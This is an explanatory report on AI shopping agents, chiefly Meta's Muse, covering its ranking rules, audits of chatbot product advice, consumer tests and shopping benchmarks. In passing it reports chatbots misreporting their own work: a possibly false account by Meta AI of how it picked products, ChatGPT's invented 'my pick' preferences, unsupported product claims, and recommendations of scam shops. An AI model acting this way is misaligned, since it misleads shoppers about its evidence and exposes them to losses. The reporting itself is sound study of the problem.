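Muse's first instruction is to save the shopper money. When it reviews its search results, it discards anything that doesn't match the request, doesn't look high quality or falls outside the normal price range for that type of product. It then ranks what is left, with well-known sellers first. The file describes it as "imperative" that the first five products displayed all fit the request and come from merchants or sites with well-known names, and the formatting rules repeat this requirement.

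The price filter removes unusually cheap products as well as unusually expensive ones, which conflicts with the first instruction. Suppose most puffer jackets cost between $80 and $300, and a new brand sells one for $45. Someone who wants to save money might be happy with it, but Muse would drop the jacket before ranking anything. Muse therefore looks for savings among normally priced products from sellers that people already know. The result also depends heavily on which products Muse treats as the same type, since $45 is suspiciously cheap for a down jacket but ordinary for a thin polyester one.

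The top-five rule applies to merchants, although commentary on the file tends to focus on brands. A new brand could presumably satisfy the rule if a big department store stocks it. However, Muse also favors brands and retailers that sell directly over resellers. The two preferences conflict for a new brand, because its own website is little known and the department store is a reseller. If the shopper names a brand, the conflict mostly disappears, because the catalog search then lists that brand's own store first, followed by other sellers.

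Muse searches Meta's catalog. It also uses a browser to search the open web on every request, "especially for home goods", unless the shopper wants only Facebook Marketplace listings. By default, the browser checks at most three merchants' sites and returns at most ten products. Neely (2026), in *Meta Muse shortlist rules compress discovery*, points out that nobody has reported how Muse picks the three sites. How it picks them may matter more than any of the ranking rules for shops that rely on the open web.

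None of these rules mentions advertising, but that is only weak reassurance on Bloomberg's question about advertisers. Companies become well known partly by advertising, so a rule that favors well-known companies will tend to favor advertisers. The rules also apply mostly to products that Muse has already found, so they reveal little about whether advertisers have an advantage in Meta's catalog search.

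Language models can also fail to follow written instructions, or follow them only loosely, and the term "well-known" is vague. Finding out how Muse behaves therefore requires giving it shopping tasks and counting the results.

### Profound's 50 prompts

Profound published such a count on October 2. It ran 50 prompts from one retail category through a single Muse account and describes the sample as small and exploratory. The study also covered Instinct, an agent that works over text messages. Rijo attributes Instinct to Meta, but MBI Deep Dives' *First Impression of Muse* describes it as a separate startup whose product came before Muse.

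On a typical prompt, Muse found and showed roughly the following:

| | Meta's catalog | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Merchants with products found | 30 | 2, from 3 sites visited |
| Products found | 60 | 4 |
| Products shown | 2 | 4 |
| Share of found products shown | About 1 in 30 | Nearly all |

Muse drew most of its candidates from the catalog but most of its recommendations from the web. Jennifer Zou, an economist at Profound, thinks it takes so many candidates from the catalog because the catalog is cheaper to search. She said that in the final choice, "much more weight is placed on candidates returned by the web search".

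Thirty merchants in the catalog compete for two places, so at least 28 of them get none. Two shops on the web share the other four places, which make up two-thirds of what the shopper sees. If Muse also follows the top-five rule, an unfamiliar merchant can place sixth at best.

The counts of catalog and web products start at different points, so the 30-fold difference in their success rates doesn't measure how strongly Muse prefers web products. The 60 catalog products are the raw results of a database search, and many of them may be poor matches. The four web products are the few that a browser brought back after visiting three shops, each of which might sell thousands of items. If every product on those three websites counted as a candidate, the web's success rate would look tiny. State of Brand suggests that the gap also arises because products from the browser search have already passed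 a check on whether the merchant is well known.

The figures are also typical values that may not come from the same prompts, so the table is not a record of one search. Muse might have found eight web products for one request and shown three, then found two for another and shown both. Zou put the catalog's median share of candidates at about 95 percent, slightly above the table's 60 out of 64, which is just under 94 percent.

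Findings from one product category and one account could easily be wrong for others. The instruction to use the browser "especially for home goods" suggests that the balance between catalog and web varies by product. The account matters because Muse remembers things about its user.

Profound's *How does personal context change LLM responses?*, published on October 29, tested the model Muse Spark 1.3 rather than the agent. Profound invented seven users, each with a file of memories modeled on the ones Muse stores, and an eighth with no memories. It ran 14 electronics prompts ten times for each user. When the same user repeated a prompt, Muse Spark's recommendations overlapped by only about 18 percent, compared with 42 percent for ChatGPT. At 18 percent, two lists of six products would share only one or two. The overlap fell by about half between a user with relevant memories and the user with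 none.

A brand that appeared in one of Muse's answers could easily be missing from the next, so a study with a single account can't show much about which brands Muse favors. The split between catalog and web is probably steadier because it depends on how Meta designed the search. Muse could replace all six products and still take four from the web. Fifty prompts are enough to make a lopsided split believable in one category, but not to establish that the usual ratio is four to two.

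### A larger test in November

Seven weeks after Profound's count, Moore and Moore (2026) published a much larger test in *Welcome to the B2A Economy*. Olivia and Justine Moore work for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and partnered with The Prompting Company, whose customers include Google and Nvidia. They gave 1,270 prompts to four agents, Muse, Instinct, Grok Bot and Dots, and collected 11,307 completed runs. If the runs were split evenly among the agents, Muse accounted for about 2,800.

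Muse was the only one of the four to fully expose its research logs. In those logs, it almost always starts with Meta's catalog and takes at most 50 options from it. It sometimes also searches with a browser, in which case it looks at three product pages on average.

This supports Profound's general picture of a broad catalog search and a very narrow look at the web. That picture no longer depends on Profound alone, although an investor and a company that works for brands have their own reasons to be interested in selling to agents. However, Profound typically saw about 60 catalog products, more than the maximum Moore and Moore report. Muse may have searched the catalog more than once for some of Profound's prompts, or Meta may have changed the limit in between.

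The other difference, which has bigger consequences, is that Muse sometimes skipped the browser search in the later test, although the September instructions call for one on nearly every request. Either Meta revised the instructions or Muse doesn't always follow them. When Muse skips the search, Meta's catalog most likely fills the four places that web products take in Profound's typical result. Even a famous shop would then have little chance of appearing if it isn't in the catalog.

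The researchers also tested how the agents weigh price against trust, according to EconoTimes' *Shopping agents often pick the same products, a16z study finds* (2026). In 275 comparisons between a cheaper seller and a more expensive but more trusted one, the agents recommended the trusted seller 72 percent of the time. A discount below 10 percent made no difference. Once the discount passed 50 percent, the agents avoided the cheaper seller.

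That closely resembles the price filter in Muse's instructions, but the results combine all four agents, only one of which is Meta's. Perhaps the other companies wrote similar rules. Language models may also avoid very cheap offers without being instructed to, because their training data contains many warnings about deals that are too good to be true. In that case, Muse would behave much as it does now even if Meta removed the price filter.

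### Who gains and who loses

Large, well-known retailers do best under the September rules. They rank higher, and Muse may be more likely to visit their websites. Established brands with their own shops also do well, especially when shoppers ask for them by name.

New brands that compete on price do worst. A low price is one of the few ways for an unknown company to get noticed, but Muse filters out products with very low prices. It also filters out unusually expensive products, so a small workshop's $900 jacket could be removed along with a $45 one. Rijo notes that small and new brands can still appear, but lower down. Neely adds that a brand Muse never evaluates won't find out it was left out. On an ordinary results page, a company can look up its position and try to improve it.

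Inclusion in a catalog helps, and smaller merchants may have more than one way to be included. RetailBoss' *Shopify Connects Its Product Catalog With Meta’s Muse AI Agent* reports that, according to Shopify, Muse searches Shopify's own catalog and lets people buy in the app with Shop Pay. This is hard to reconcile with Rijo's statement that the only products shoppers can buy without leaving the chat are those in Meta's catalog. The arrangement with Shopify was new in late September, when Profound obtained the file, so the file may predate it. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp, US only* mentions an independent inspection of Muse's code that found three checkout paths.

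There is a good case for rules like these. Fraudulent shops often lure people with very low prices, and an agent that can spend money should probably be more careful than a search engine that only shows links. If Muse recommends a counterfeit jacket, the shopper loses money, and Meta loses some of the trust it needs for people to let an agent buy things. Well-known merchants also have a reputation to protect and tend to have more reviews, which makes quality easier to check. EconoTimes reports that when two retailers charged the same price in the November test, the agents chose the one with the better return policy 86 percent of the time. Most shoppers would probably do the same. Rijo compares the rules to the choices of a human merchandiser at a department store.

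But fame is a crude proxy for these qualities. Muse could check a shop's return policy and reviews directly, and it could show the $45 jacket with a warning that the price is unusually low and the company is new. Some people would gladly take that risk. Someone who asks an agent to find the best jacket may also believe it has looked everywhere, whereas a shopper in a department store knows that somebody has selected the stock and that there are other shops nearby.

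Shoppers can influence the agents' choices to some extent by being specific. Moore and Moore found that for broad requests, the agents chose mainly on price and reviews and tended to pick the same products. Given a choice between the Shark FlexStyle hairdryer and the more expensive Dyson Airwrap, they picked the Shark in 91 percent of cases. They chose the Dyson 51 percent of the time if the user mentioned fine or color-treated hair, and 88 percent of the time if the user needed it every day. This is encouraging for a specialized brand with a real advantage, as long as the agent finds its product. The test couldn't measure that because it named both hairdryers in advance.

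### When the retailer supplies the list

Muse's connection with Walmart leaves part of the product choice to the retailer. The Ukrainian report *ШІ агент Muse взявся обслуговувати Чорну п'ятницю Walmart* (Сизов, 2026) describes how it works. The shopper signs in to a Walmart account through the Muse app and asks for a product. Muse sends the request to Walmart, which returns matching products and helps fill the cart.

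Manic argues that Walmart's ranking therefore limits what Muse can choose, and that neither shoppers nor sellers can see how Walmart ranks the list. For example, if Walmart stocks 300 kettles and returns 20, Muse could read every review of those 20 and still miss the best kettle for the shopper because it was ranked 21st. Even if Muse were neutral, it could pass on any preferences built into Walmart's ranking.

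A retailer may prefer some products over others, for example because it earns more on its own brand, has old stock to clear or takes money from suppliers for better placement. *Who Gets Paid When AI Does the Shopping?* (Immerman and Rodriguez, 2026) contrasts Amazon, which banned Muse and has a large advertising business to protect, with Shopify, which welcomed the agent and has no ad business on that scale. The paper argues that AI assistants threaten Amazon's profits by becoming the place where people decide what to buy. A retailer that supplies the list of products can accept agents and still keep some influence over that decision, which may be part of the appeal for Walmart.

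Walmart says that Muse doesn't get access to a customer's purchase history or other personal information. But the customer is signed in, so Walmart knows who is asking and could tailor the list to what that person usually buys or spends. Muse couldn't easily distinguish a tailored list from a neutral one.

These worries have limits. Walmart wants to make a sale, so it has little to gain from including bad kettles in its results, and it knows better than an outside agent what is in stock. Muse could also send several differently worded requests or compare Walmart's products with those of other shops, if Meta has designed it to do so. A similar problem exists inside Meta's own catalog, where Meta's search selects the 50 or 60 products that Muse compares.

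Even complete control of the list wouldn't determine which product the agent picks. *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify's Catalog* (Manic, 2026) reports that three of Anthropic's Claude models chose from the same 20 Shopify products 1,980 times in total and never agreed on the top one. If Muse behaves similarly, Meta could change which products people buy by updating the underlying model, even if the shopping rules and retailers' lists stayed the same.

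## Audits of the shopping advice chatbots give

An audit records the answers an agent gives shoppers, who never see its instructions or most of the products it passed over. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most thorough audit of AI shopping advice so far. Around the start of September, the researchers put 117 real questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's search summaries (AI Overviews).

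The September audit did not cover Meta AI. The auditors chose the assistants with the largest market share, which were also the only ones the European Union had designated as very large online search engines, a status that brings stricter legal duties. Apart from the commercial studies by Profound and Andreessen Horowitz, no audit or consumer-group test from 2026 seems to cover product suggestions from Meta AI or Muse, at least in English. For Meta's tools, the audit is mainly useful as a point of comparison and as a method others could copy.

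### How the audit worked

The questions came from two public collections of people's conversations with language models. These users are more interested in technology than the average shopper, but they wrote the questions for their own reasons rather than for a study. The researchers found 2,528 requests for commercial advice and narrowed a portion of them down to 117 about physical products. They dropped any question that named a price, place, year or particular product, or that set more than one condition. The typical question was eight words long, and the researchers kept the original spelling mistakes.

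A request for a waterproof puffer jacket under $150 would therefore not have qualified. The results apply to broad requests, which leave a chatbot a lot of room to choose.

The researchers asked each question three times under five conditions: on the ChatGPT website, on the Gemini website, through each company's API (which software developers use to access its models), and in Google Search. Of the 1,755 attempts, 1,536 produced a response. Almost all the missing responses were AI Overviews, which the researchers could recover from only 134 of 351 Google searches.

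For the two chatbots, the researchers' software opened a fresh browser each time, logged out and with no earlier conversations, and connected from an address in the Netherlands. Repeats of a question were usually about two hours apart. This setup removes nearly everything a company could use to tailor an answer to a person, so differences between repeats come mostly from the system itself. Bloomberg's single test of Meta AI had no repeats to compare.

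### How the chatbots present their picks

AI tools may give very different kinds of answer when asked which phone has the best camera. In one example from the audit, Google's overview said the Oppo Find X9 Ultra "is widely rated as" the best, while ChatGPT called the iPhone 17 Pro Max "my pick right now".

This was typical. ChatGPT stated a first-person preference in 79 percent of the consumer-facing answers in which it recommended a product or brand, compared with 7 percent for Gemini and 2 percent for AI Overviews. It also called a product the best in 73 percent of its answers, compared with 43 percent for Gemini and 48 percent for AI Overviews. ChatGPT asked the user a question in 82 percent of answers, slightly less often than Google's two products, so it often gave a firm recommendation and asked for more information in the same reply.

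An OpenAI model labeled the answers, after the researchers had compared its labels with human ones on a sample. Its agreement with people on first-person preferences was 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. That is high enough to trust a gap as large as 79 versus 7 percent, but the gap between Gemini and AI Overviews on the word "best" is small enough that it could be noise.

A phrase like "my pick" suggests that somebody has compared the phones and formed an opinion, but ChatGPT has never used either phone and may recommend the other one the next time someone asks. Nobody has published a similar count for Meta AI, so it is unclear whether its bullet points read more like ChatGPT's personal advice or Google's summaries.

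### How much the products change

To measure consistency, the researchers used the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of products that appear in both lists divided by the number of distinct products in the two lists together. In symbols, for lists A and B:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose a shopper asks for puffer jackets twice and gets five each time, with two jackets in both lists. The lists contain eight different jackets, so the overlap score is 2/8, or 0.25. Scores range from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists.

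The table gives the average overlap between answers to the same question when it is repeated. The middle column converts that overlap to lists of five, which is only a rough guide because real answers vary in length.

| | Overlap of products | Products shared by two lists of five | Overlap of websites shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.178 | Between one and two | 0.260 |
| Gemini | 0.287 | Slightly more than two | 0.298 |
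| AI Overviews | 0.421 | About three | 0.459 |

ChatGPT worded its recommendations the most confidently, but they were also the least consistent. Asking it the same question twice changed the list of products about as much as switching from ChatGPT to AI Overviews. The overlap measure counts every product in an answer, so it doesn't show how often the top pick changed.

The true overlaps are probably higher than these figures, because the researchers counted "Apple iPhone 14" and "iPhone 14" as two products. This can change the score a lot when lists are short. If one more jacket in the example above were in both lists under different names, the correct score would be 3/7, or about 0.43, instead of 0.25. A chatbot that names products inconsistently will therefore look less stable than it is, and inconsistent names could also account for some of the measured difference between ChatGPT and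 Google.

The measure also ignores order, so two lists with the same five jackets score 1 even if the first jacket in one is last in the other. That would be a big difference in a carousel, so an audit of Meta's shopping mode would also need to record positions.

Other studies also found that recommendations change, though they counted different things. *AI brand or product recommendations are extremely inconsistent* (Neerman, March 2026) reported that rankings from ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI changed almost every time, and that the same brand rarely came first twice. A firm's own study, *Why AI Product Recommendations Keep Changing*, ran 132 shopping queries three times each through ChatGPT and Google's AI. The two systems named the same product as the best choice 47 percent of the time. This may seem much more stable than the Dutch figures because two systems can easily agree on a famous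 favorite while the rest of their lists differ.

The overlap scores in Profound's study of Muse Spark are hard to compare with those in the September audit. Profound found more than twice as much overlap for ChatGPT as the audit did, perhaps because it used different prompts or matched product names differently. Muse Spark's score in Profound's study was about the same as ChatGPT's in the audit, but ChatGPT was far steadier than Muse Spark when Profound gave both the same prompts.

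Changing recommendations are not necessarily bad advice. There may be 30 good puffer jackets that suit a vague request, and a shopper who gets five of them today and a different five tomorrow has lost nothing. Small brands might even benefit, since each would be recommended occasionally. But products that replace each other every two hours can't all be the "best". In 27 to 40 percent of questions, depending on the system, the chatbot called something the best in some repeats but not in others.

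### Sources and the developer version

Many chatbots link to the pages behind an answer, which should help people check it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that ChatGPT and Gemini typically showed three websites each. When both answered the same question, only 5.4 percent of the websites appeared in both lists on average, and in 76.7 percent of comparisons the lists had no website in common. In the remaining comparisons, the overlap averaged about 23 percent, roughly the overlap between two lists of three that share one website.

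ChatGPT relied most on professional reviews, and the sites it showed most often were TechRadar and Tom's Guide. AI Overviews leaned toward ordinary people's opinions. Among overviews with sources, 35 percent linked to Reddit and 30 percent to YouTube. The researchers treat their sorting of websites into types as exploratory because they did not systematically compare it with human judgments, but the count of Reddit links doesn't depend on that sorting.

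An auditor could do the same count for Meta's shopping mode, recording how many of its recommendations lead back to creators' posts on Instagram or Facebook and how many to independent reviews. The result would give shoppers some idea of whose opinions they were getting, even though a high share from Instagram would be no surprise.

The links are still an incomplete record of what influenced an answer. Through ChatGPT's API, the researchers could see that a search returned about 37 pages on average and the answer cited about three. The uncited pages may also have influenced the answer, and some of the cited ones may have had little effect on which product ChatGPT recommended.

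The API was also a poor stand-in for the website. The researchers sent each question to it a fraction of a second after they captured the website's answer. ChatGPT's website and API shared 12.0 percent of their sources on average, and Gemini's shared 14.8 percent. Compared with their websites, Gemini's API was far more likely to show YouTube and Reddit, and ChatGPT's API showed manufacturers' sites more often.

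Two visits to the ChatGPT website shared only 26.0 percent of their sources, so a near-complete match between the API and the website was not to be expected. Still, their 12.0 percent overlap is less than half that figure, and the steady tilt toward certain kinds of site is hard to explain by chance. The researchers can't identify the cause. ChatGPT did not show logged-out visitors which model answered them, so the website and the API may have run different ones.

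Most research on AI shopping uses developer access to the models, which is cheaper and easier to control. Profound's figures for Muse Spark came from the model rather than the agent, so they may not match what shoppers see in the Meta AI app. The app adds a product search, instructions and perhaps a memory of earlier conversations, and any of these could change which products it recommends.

### Finding out why

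If an audit of shopping mode found that half the jackets shown came from Facebook advertisers, repeating the audit wouldn't show whether Meta ranks advertisers higher or advertisers have uploaded more listings.

An auditor could narrow the possibilities by pairing each advertiser with a similar company that doesn't advertise, or by following the same company before and after it starts buying ads. The September audit made no such comparison. Because its sessions were logged out, it also didn't test how memory or personal data affect recommendations, which would matter a great deal for Meta because it has so much data about its users.

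Company records would help more. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on large online platforms. The designation requires independent audits and gives researchers a right to certain data. Meta AI did not have this status during the September audit, so outsiders had to rely on what they could see on a screen.

### The consumer-group test that ranked Meta AI last

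In September 2025, Which?, a British consumer organization, tested six AI tools with 40 questions about money, law, health and diet, and consumer rights and travel. The test did not cover product choice, so its results do not rank the tools as shopping assistants. Meta AI came last with 55 percent, behind ChatGPT (64), Copilot (68), Gemini (69), AI Overviews (70) and Perplexity (71).

Experts at Which? marked the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility. Ethical responsibility covered whether an answer included clear warnings, such as advice to see a doctor. A tool could therefore lose marks for omitting a warning that would not be needed in product advice, such as a reply about kettles.

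Some of Meta AI's mistakes were serious. It gave the wrong time limits and amounts for flight-delay compensation, and it advised against using vaping to quit smoking, which contradicts National Health Service advice. It also wrongly suggested that people could leave any broadband contract without a penalty if the connection was too slow. But Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* describes a trick question on which Meta AI did better than ChatGPT. Which? asked how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for a tax-free savings account, although the limit was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error, while Meta AI corrected it and suggested what to do with the other £5,000.

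A chatbot that misreads rules about compensation may also misread a shop's return policy. But the test took place about seven months before Meta released Muse Spark and shopping mode, so it covered an older model without the product search Meta has since added. The test supports the claim that Meta AI was behind its rivals on everyday advice in 2025, though it is very weak evidence about which jackets Meta AI recommends now.

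### Whether the products were any good

A chatbot that recommended the same dangerous cot every time would get a perfect score for consistency. Finding out whether a recommendation is good requires testing the product, which is expensive, and academic auditors rarely do it. Consumer groups have an advantage because they already have their own test results.

Only one such test, CHOICE's *Can you trust AI to recommend products?*, appears to include Meta AI. In October 2024, the Australian consumer group asked the free versions of ChatGPT and Meta AI to suggest five good products in several household categories, then checked the suggestions against its own reviews. Meta AI's picks included a Stokke bassinet and a portable cot from Kmart. Both had failed CHOICE's safety tests because parts of the mattress were not firm enough, so a baby who rolled over could suffocate.

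Both companies disputed the results. Stokke had an accredited laboratory retest its mattress, which passed, and Kmart produced reports from other laboratories that its products met safety standards. Australia had no bassinet standard when CHOICE tested the Stokke, and for portable cots CHOICE used a voluntary standard that is stricter than the law. Meta AI was therefore recommending products that people could legally buy, and whether it was wrong to do so depends on how much weight it should give an independent tester's findings.

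When CHOICE asked Meta AI how it had chosen the products, it indicated that it relied solely on retailers' websites. This may not be true, because chatbots often give plausible but false accounts of how they work. If it is true, it would explain the picks, since a shop has no reason to mention a failed safety test on its product page. Meta only pointed CHOICE to its disclaimer that the chatbot can make mistakes.

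CHOICE published five of the "most dubious" suggestions, two from Meta AI and three from ChatGPT, but did not say what share of either chatbot's suggestions were bad. It also said that the chatbots occasionally found good products. The two Meta AI examples show that it could recommend a product with a known safety problem, but not how often it did. Meta has since replaced the model.

Morgan's *AI told us to buy these 8 products*, an undated article for Which?, describes a broader test of ChatGPT alone, with dozens of requests across 20 product categories. Experts judged that less than half of the searches they analyzed returned a good set of recommendations. ChatGPT recommended a child car seat that had passed the legally required crash tests but did badly in Which?'s own tests at higher speeds, and a phone whose guaranteed security updates had ended in August 2023.

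When asked for fitness trackers with accurate step tracking, ChatGPT suggested a Xiaomi band and praised its step tracking, but Which? gave the band one star out of five for measuring distance from steps. OpenAI's product accuracy measure, the share of suggestions that meet the shopper's requirements, works well for price or screen size because anyone can check those on a product page. Accurate step counting is also a requirement, but a model that has only the manufacturer's description would probably mark this band as meeting it.

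Which? and CHOICE depend on people paying for expert reviews, and free chatbots compete with them, so they have a reason to publish the worst examples. Their laboratory results are still far better evidence about a vacuum cleaner than anything in a chatbot's answer.

### Wrong facts and risky shops

Several other tests have looked for errors that can be found without a laboratory, though again the named chatbots don't include Meta AI. The startup Product.ai asked 220 shopping questions five times each in paid and free versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. According to The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026), 86 percent of the questions produced a factual conflict that occurred repeatedly, often over prices or specifications. Product.ai's business is checking product claims, so it benefits from a high figure. Some conflicts may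 also be harmless, because two different prices for the same television can both be right if they come from different shops. Price differences between shops can't explain conflicting specifications, or the nonexistent car models that popular AI tools sometimes suggested in a test by Consumer Reports.

A fake shop can cost a shopper far more than a wrong specification. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports on a November study in which the company Podqi asked chatbots where to buy about 151 brands. Perplexity showed risky sites in 15 percent of its answers, ChatGPT in 8 percent and Gemini in 4 percent. These included sites that impersonated real retailers and sites that sold knockoffs. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57 percent recommended shopping there and only 9 percent warned against it.

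Muse's September instructions to prefer well-known merchants and filter for unusually low prices look like a sensible defense against scam sites, but a scammer can get around them by impersonating a famous shop and charging normal prices. Podqi found that smaller brands were the most likely to lose out to scam sites, so the instructions might work well for Lululemon but badly for little-known brands.

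Which? could now repeat its ChatGPT test on Muse, which has since become available in Britain. GeekRadar explained that Muse stops for approval before each purchase, so a tester could ask for a child car seat, write down the product and shop shown at the checkout, and refuse the purchase. After repeating this enough times with different accounts, Which? could check the seats against its own crash test results.

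## Benchmarks and controlled tests of models

Crash-testing car seats is expensive, so researchers who want to compare many AI models usually write a fixed set of shopping tasks, decide in advance what a good answer must contain, and score every model against those criteria. A benchmark like this can measure how often the suggested products meet the request. Finding out why a model picks one suitable jacket over another takes an experiment in which the products stay the same and something else changes, such as their order, a label or the shopper's gender.

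### OpenAI's scores for product accuracy

OpenAI's product accuracy is the share of suggested products that meet all the shopper's requirements, so a product that narrowly misses one counts as a failure. Suppose someone who wants a laptop under $1,000 with a screen over 15 inches gets five suggestions. Three meet both conditions, one costs $1,100 and one has a 14-inch screen. Product accuracy is 60 percent, although many shoppers would consider paying the extra $100.

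OpenAI used this measure in November 2025 to compare its new shopping model with its other models. The Decoder's *OpenAI turns ChatGPT into a shopping agent that researches and compares products* reproduces all four of OpenAI's scores: 64 percent for shopping research, 56 for GPT-5-Thinking, 52 for GPT-5-Thinking-mini and 37 for ChatGPT Search. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) also gives 64 percent for shopping research. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Adds Shopping Research For Product Discovery* instead gives it 52 percent, against 37 percent for ChatGPT Search, but 52 percent is the score of GPT-5-Thinking-mini, the model that OpenAI trained further to make the shopping version.

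The shopping model beat ChatGPT Search by 27 points, but the two differ in many ways. The model it was trained from scored 52 percent. The shopping model beat that score by 12 points, which is a better estimate of what the extra training achieved. It also beat GPT-5-Thinking, a larger model, by 8 points.

Even so, more than a third of its suggestions failed at least one requirement. OpenAI chose difficult searches with many conditions, so the failure rate for an ordinary request is probably lower. OpenAI also designed both the test and the training, and a company that does this can easily end up training a model on the kind of question used to grade it. The announcement doesn't include the number of searches in the test.

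### A harder test from late 2025

*ShoppingComp* (Tou, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a public benchmark built at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Its 145 questions cover 558 scenarios, meaning the separate needs or situations within a question. Thirty-five experts spent more than 1,000 hours on it, and 15 annotators spent another 3,000 hours checking products and collecting evidence.

Many of the requirements are implicit. A request for a rice cooker for a family of three or four doesn't state a capacity, but the experts inferred that it means about three liters. Sixty-six of the questions have eight or more requirements. The researchers removed questions that had more than ten correct products or that most of the AI agents they tried could answer, so low scores partly reflect how they built the test.

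For each question, the experts and annotators compiled a list of real products that meet every requirement. In one case they started with 34 gaming mice and kept three. The main score compares a model's suggestions with that list. Precision is the share of the suggestions that are on the list, recall is the share of the list that the model found, and F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

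A model that suggests six mice, two of which are on the list of three, has a precision of 33 percent, a recall of 67 percent and an F1 of 44 percent.

GPT-5.2 scored 17.76 percent on this measure and Gemini 3 Pro 15.82 percent. A chart in the paper labels F1 "Product Accuracy", but it isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 64 percent because F1 also falls when a model leaves out good products. Tou and colleagues also report a Score of Products, the average share of requirements that each suggested product meets. The five laptops above would score 80 percent, because the two near misses each meet one of the two conditions.

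| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Score of Products | Safety questions passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 38.5% | 24.6% | 30.0% | 68.2% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13.5% | 26.0% | 17.8% | 52.1% | 35.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.3% | 16.4% | 15.8% | 57.1% | 28.3% |
| ChatGPT deep research | 17.7% | 30.9% | 22.5% | 59.3% | 37.9% |
| Gemini deep research | 21.2% | 24.4% | 22.7% | 62.4% | 34.1% |

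The experts' own F1 was only 30 percent, so a score of 18 percent is better than it sounds. GPT-5.2 found slightly more of the listed products than the experts did, but its precision was lower because it also included products that met only some of the requirements. A shopper who gets seven computer mice, only one of them suitable, still has to do most of the work of choosing.

The scores depend on which AI model did the grading. GPT-5's Score of Products was 48.7 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and 36.6 percent with DeepSeek-V3.2. The three models that the researchers regraded kept the same order under every judge, so the rankings are more trustworthy than the percentages.

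Forty-eight of the questions contain a safety trap, such as a plan that would put a metal container in a microwave. A model passes if it detects the danger and gives a suitable warning or a safer alternative. GPT-5.2 passed about 17 of the 48 on average, while the experts passed 37. The older GPT-5 beat GPT-5.2 by less than one question.

### Newer models with the products supplied

These scores are now out of date. In November 2026, *CARTBench* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported results for ten newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Several of the researchers work at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company with a shopping business.

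The benchmark has 169 cases taken from real shopping conversations, with 1,603 product records. The cases have complications that are common in real requests. In one, the date for giving a present has passed, everything must fit in a single bag, and nobody knows what is on the hospital's list. A good answer has to leave out the present, which no longer matters, and avoid guessing what is on the list.

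Experts wrote 1,328 criteria for the answers. Core criteria cover what any acceptable answer must do, such as respecting the shopper's conditions and sticking to the facts in the product records. Excellence criteria cover advice that helps the shopper decide, such as a clear comparison or a recommendation that depends on something they haven't settled yet.

| | Core | Respecting requirements (part of Core) | Excellence |
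|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.9% | 97.0% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.4% | 97.6% | 37.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0% | 93.8% | 39.8% |

The scores of 18 percent and 96 percent, a year apart, aren't directly comparable because the tests differ. ShoppingComp requires a model to find products on the web, whereas Dai and colleagues supply the products, don't allow browsing, and give every model a set of principles for good answers. The newer scores show that a current model given accurate records usually respects the shopper's conditions, but not how often it would have found the right products by itself.

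The most common Core failure, at 31 percent of failures, was a claim about a product that its record didn't support. Another 22 percent were promises that a product would suit the shopper when the facts didn't justify it. An example is a promise that a jacket will keep someone warm on a winter hike, based only on the filling listed in its record. Meta AI's short reasons for each recommendation could contain the same mistake, and a shopper would find it hard to catch without opening the product page.

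Some of the benchmark's results warrant caution. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the models tested, produced the initial grades. One expert then reviewed the grades and agreed with 99.7 percent of them, which is remarkably high for judgments about good advice. GPT-6.1 Sol passed every safety check, but the pattern of the scores implies that there were only about 15 checks.

Two other benchmarks focus on what shoppers don't say. *EComAgentBench* (2026) hides some requirements, which the agent has to recover from the request, from the shopper's profile or by asking. *RealWorldShop* (2026) tests longer conversations in which an agent may need to revise an earlier assumption or decide when to ask a question. Meta's tool faced a similar problem with the request for puffer jackets, which didn't mention gender.

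### Position, price and labels

A benchmark with a list of correct answers shows little about how a model chooses among several products that all meet the request. Allouah and colleagues (2025) studied that choice in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, using an imitation online shop in which an AI agent sees eight products and buys one. Across thousands of trials, they shuffled the products' positions, changed their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and added labels such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick". They assigned the labels at random, so a difference in sales must come from the label rather than the quality of the product.

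They analyzed the choices with a conditional logit model, a standard tool in economics. It gives every product i a utility U, which adds up the effects of its price, rating, position and so on, and turns the utilities into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(Uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Uⱼ)

An effect of size β therefore multiplies a product's odds by exp(β). For GPT-4.1, the Overall Pick label had an effect of 0.802, which multiplies the odds by 2.23. A product with a 10 percent chance has odds of 1 to 9, so the label raises its chance to 19.9 percent.

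The table shows how far each change moves a product that starts at 10 percent. The price and review rows are this report's own calculations from the published effects.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
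| Price 10 percent higher | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |

The effects run in sensible directions, but some are unreasonably large. Raising a product's star rating by only 0.1 doubled its chances of being chosen by GPT-4.1. The same increase would have let a seller charge 67 percent more without losing sales from that model.

The model also has a single slope for price, so it can't show the point at which a low price starts to look suspicious. Moore and Moore's later test of Muse and three other agents found that point at discounts of more than half.

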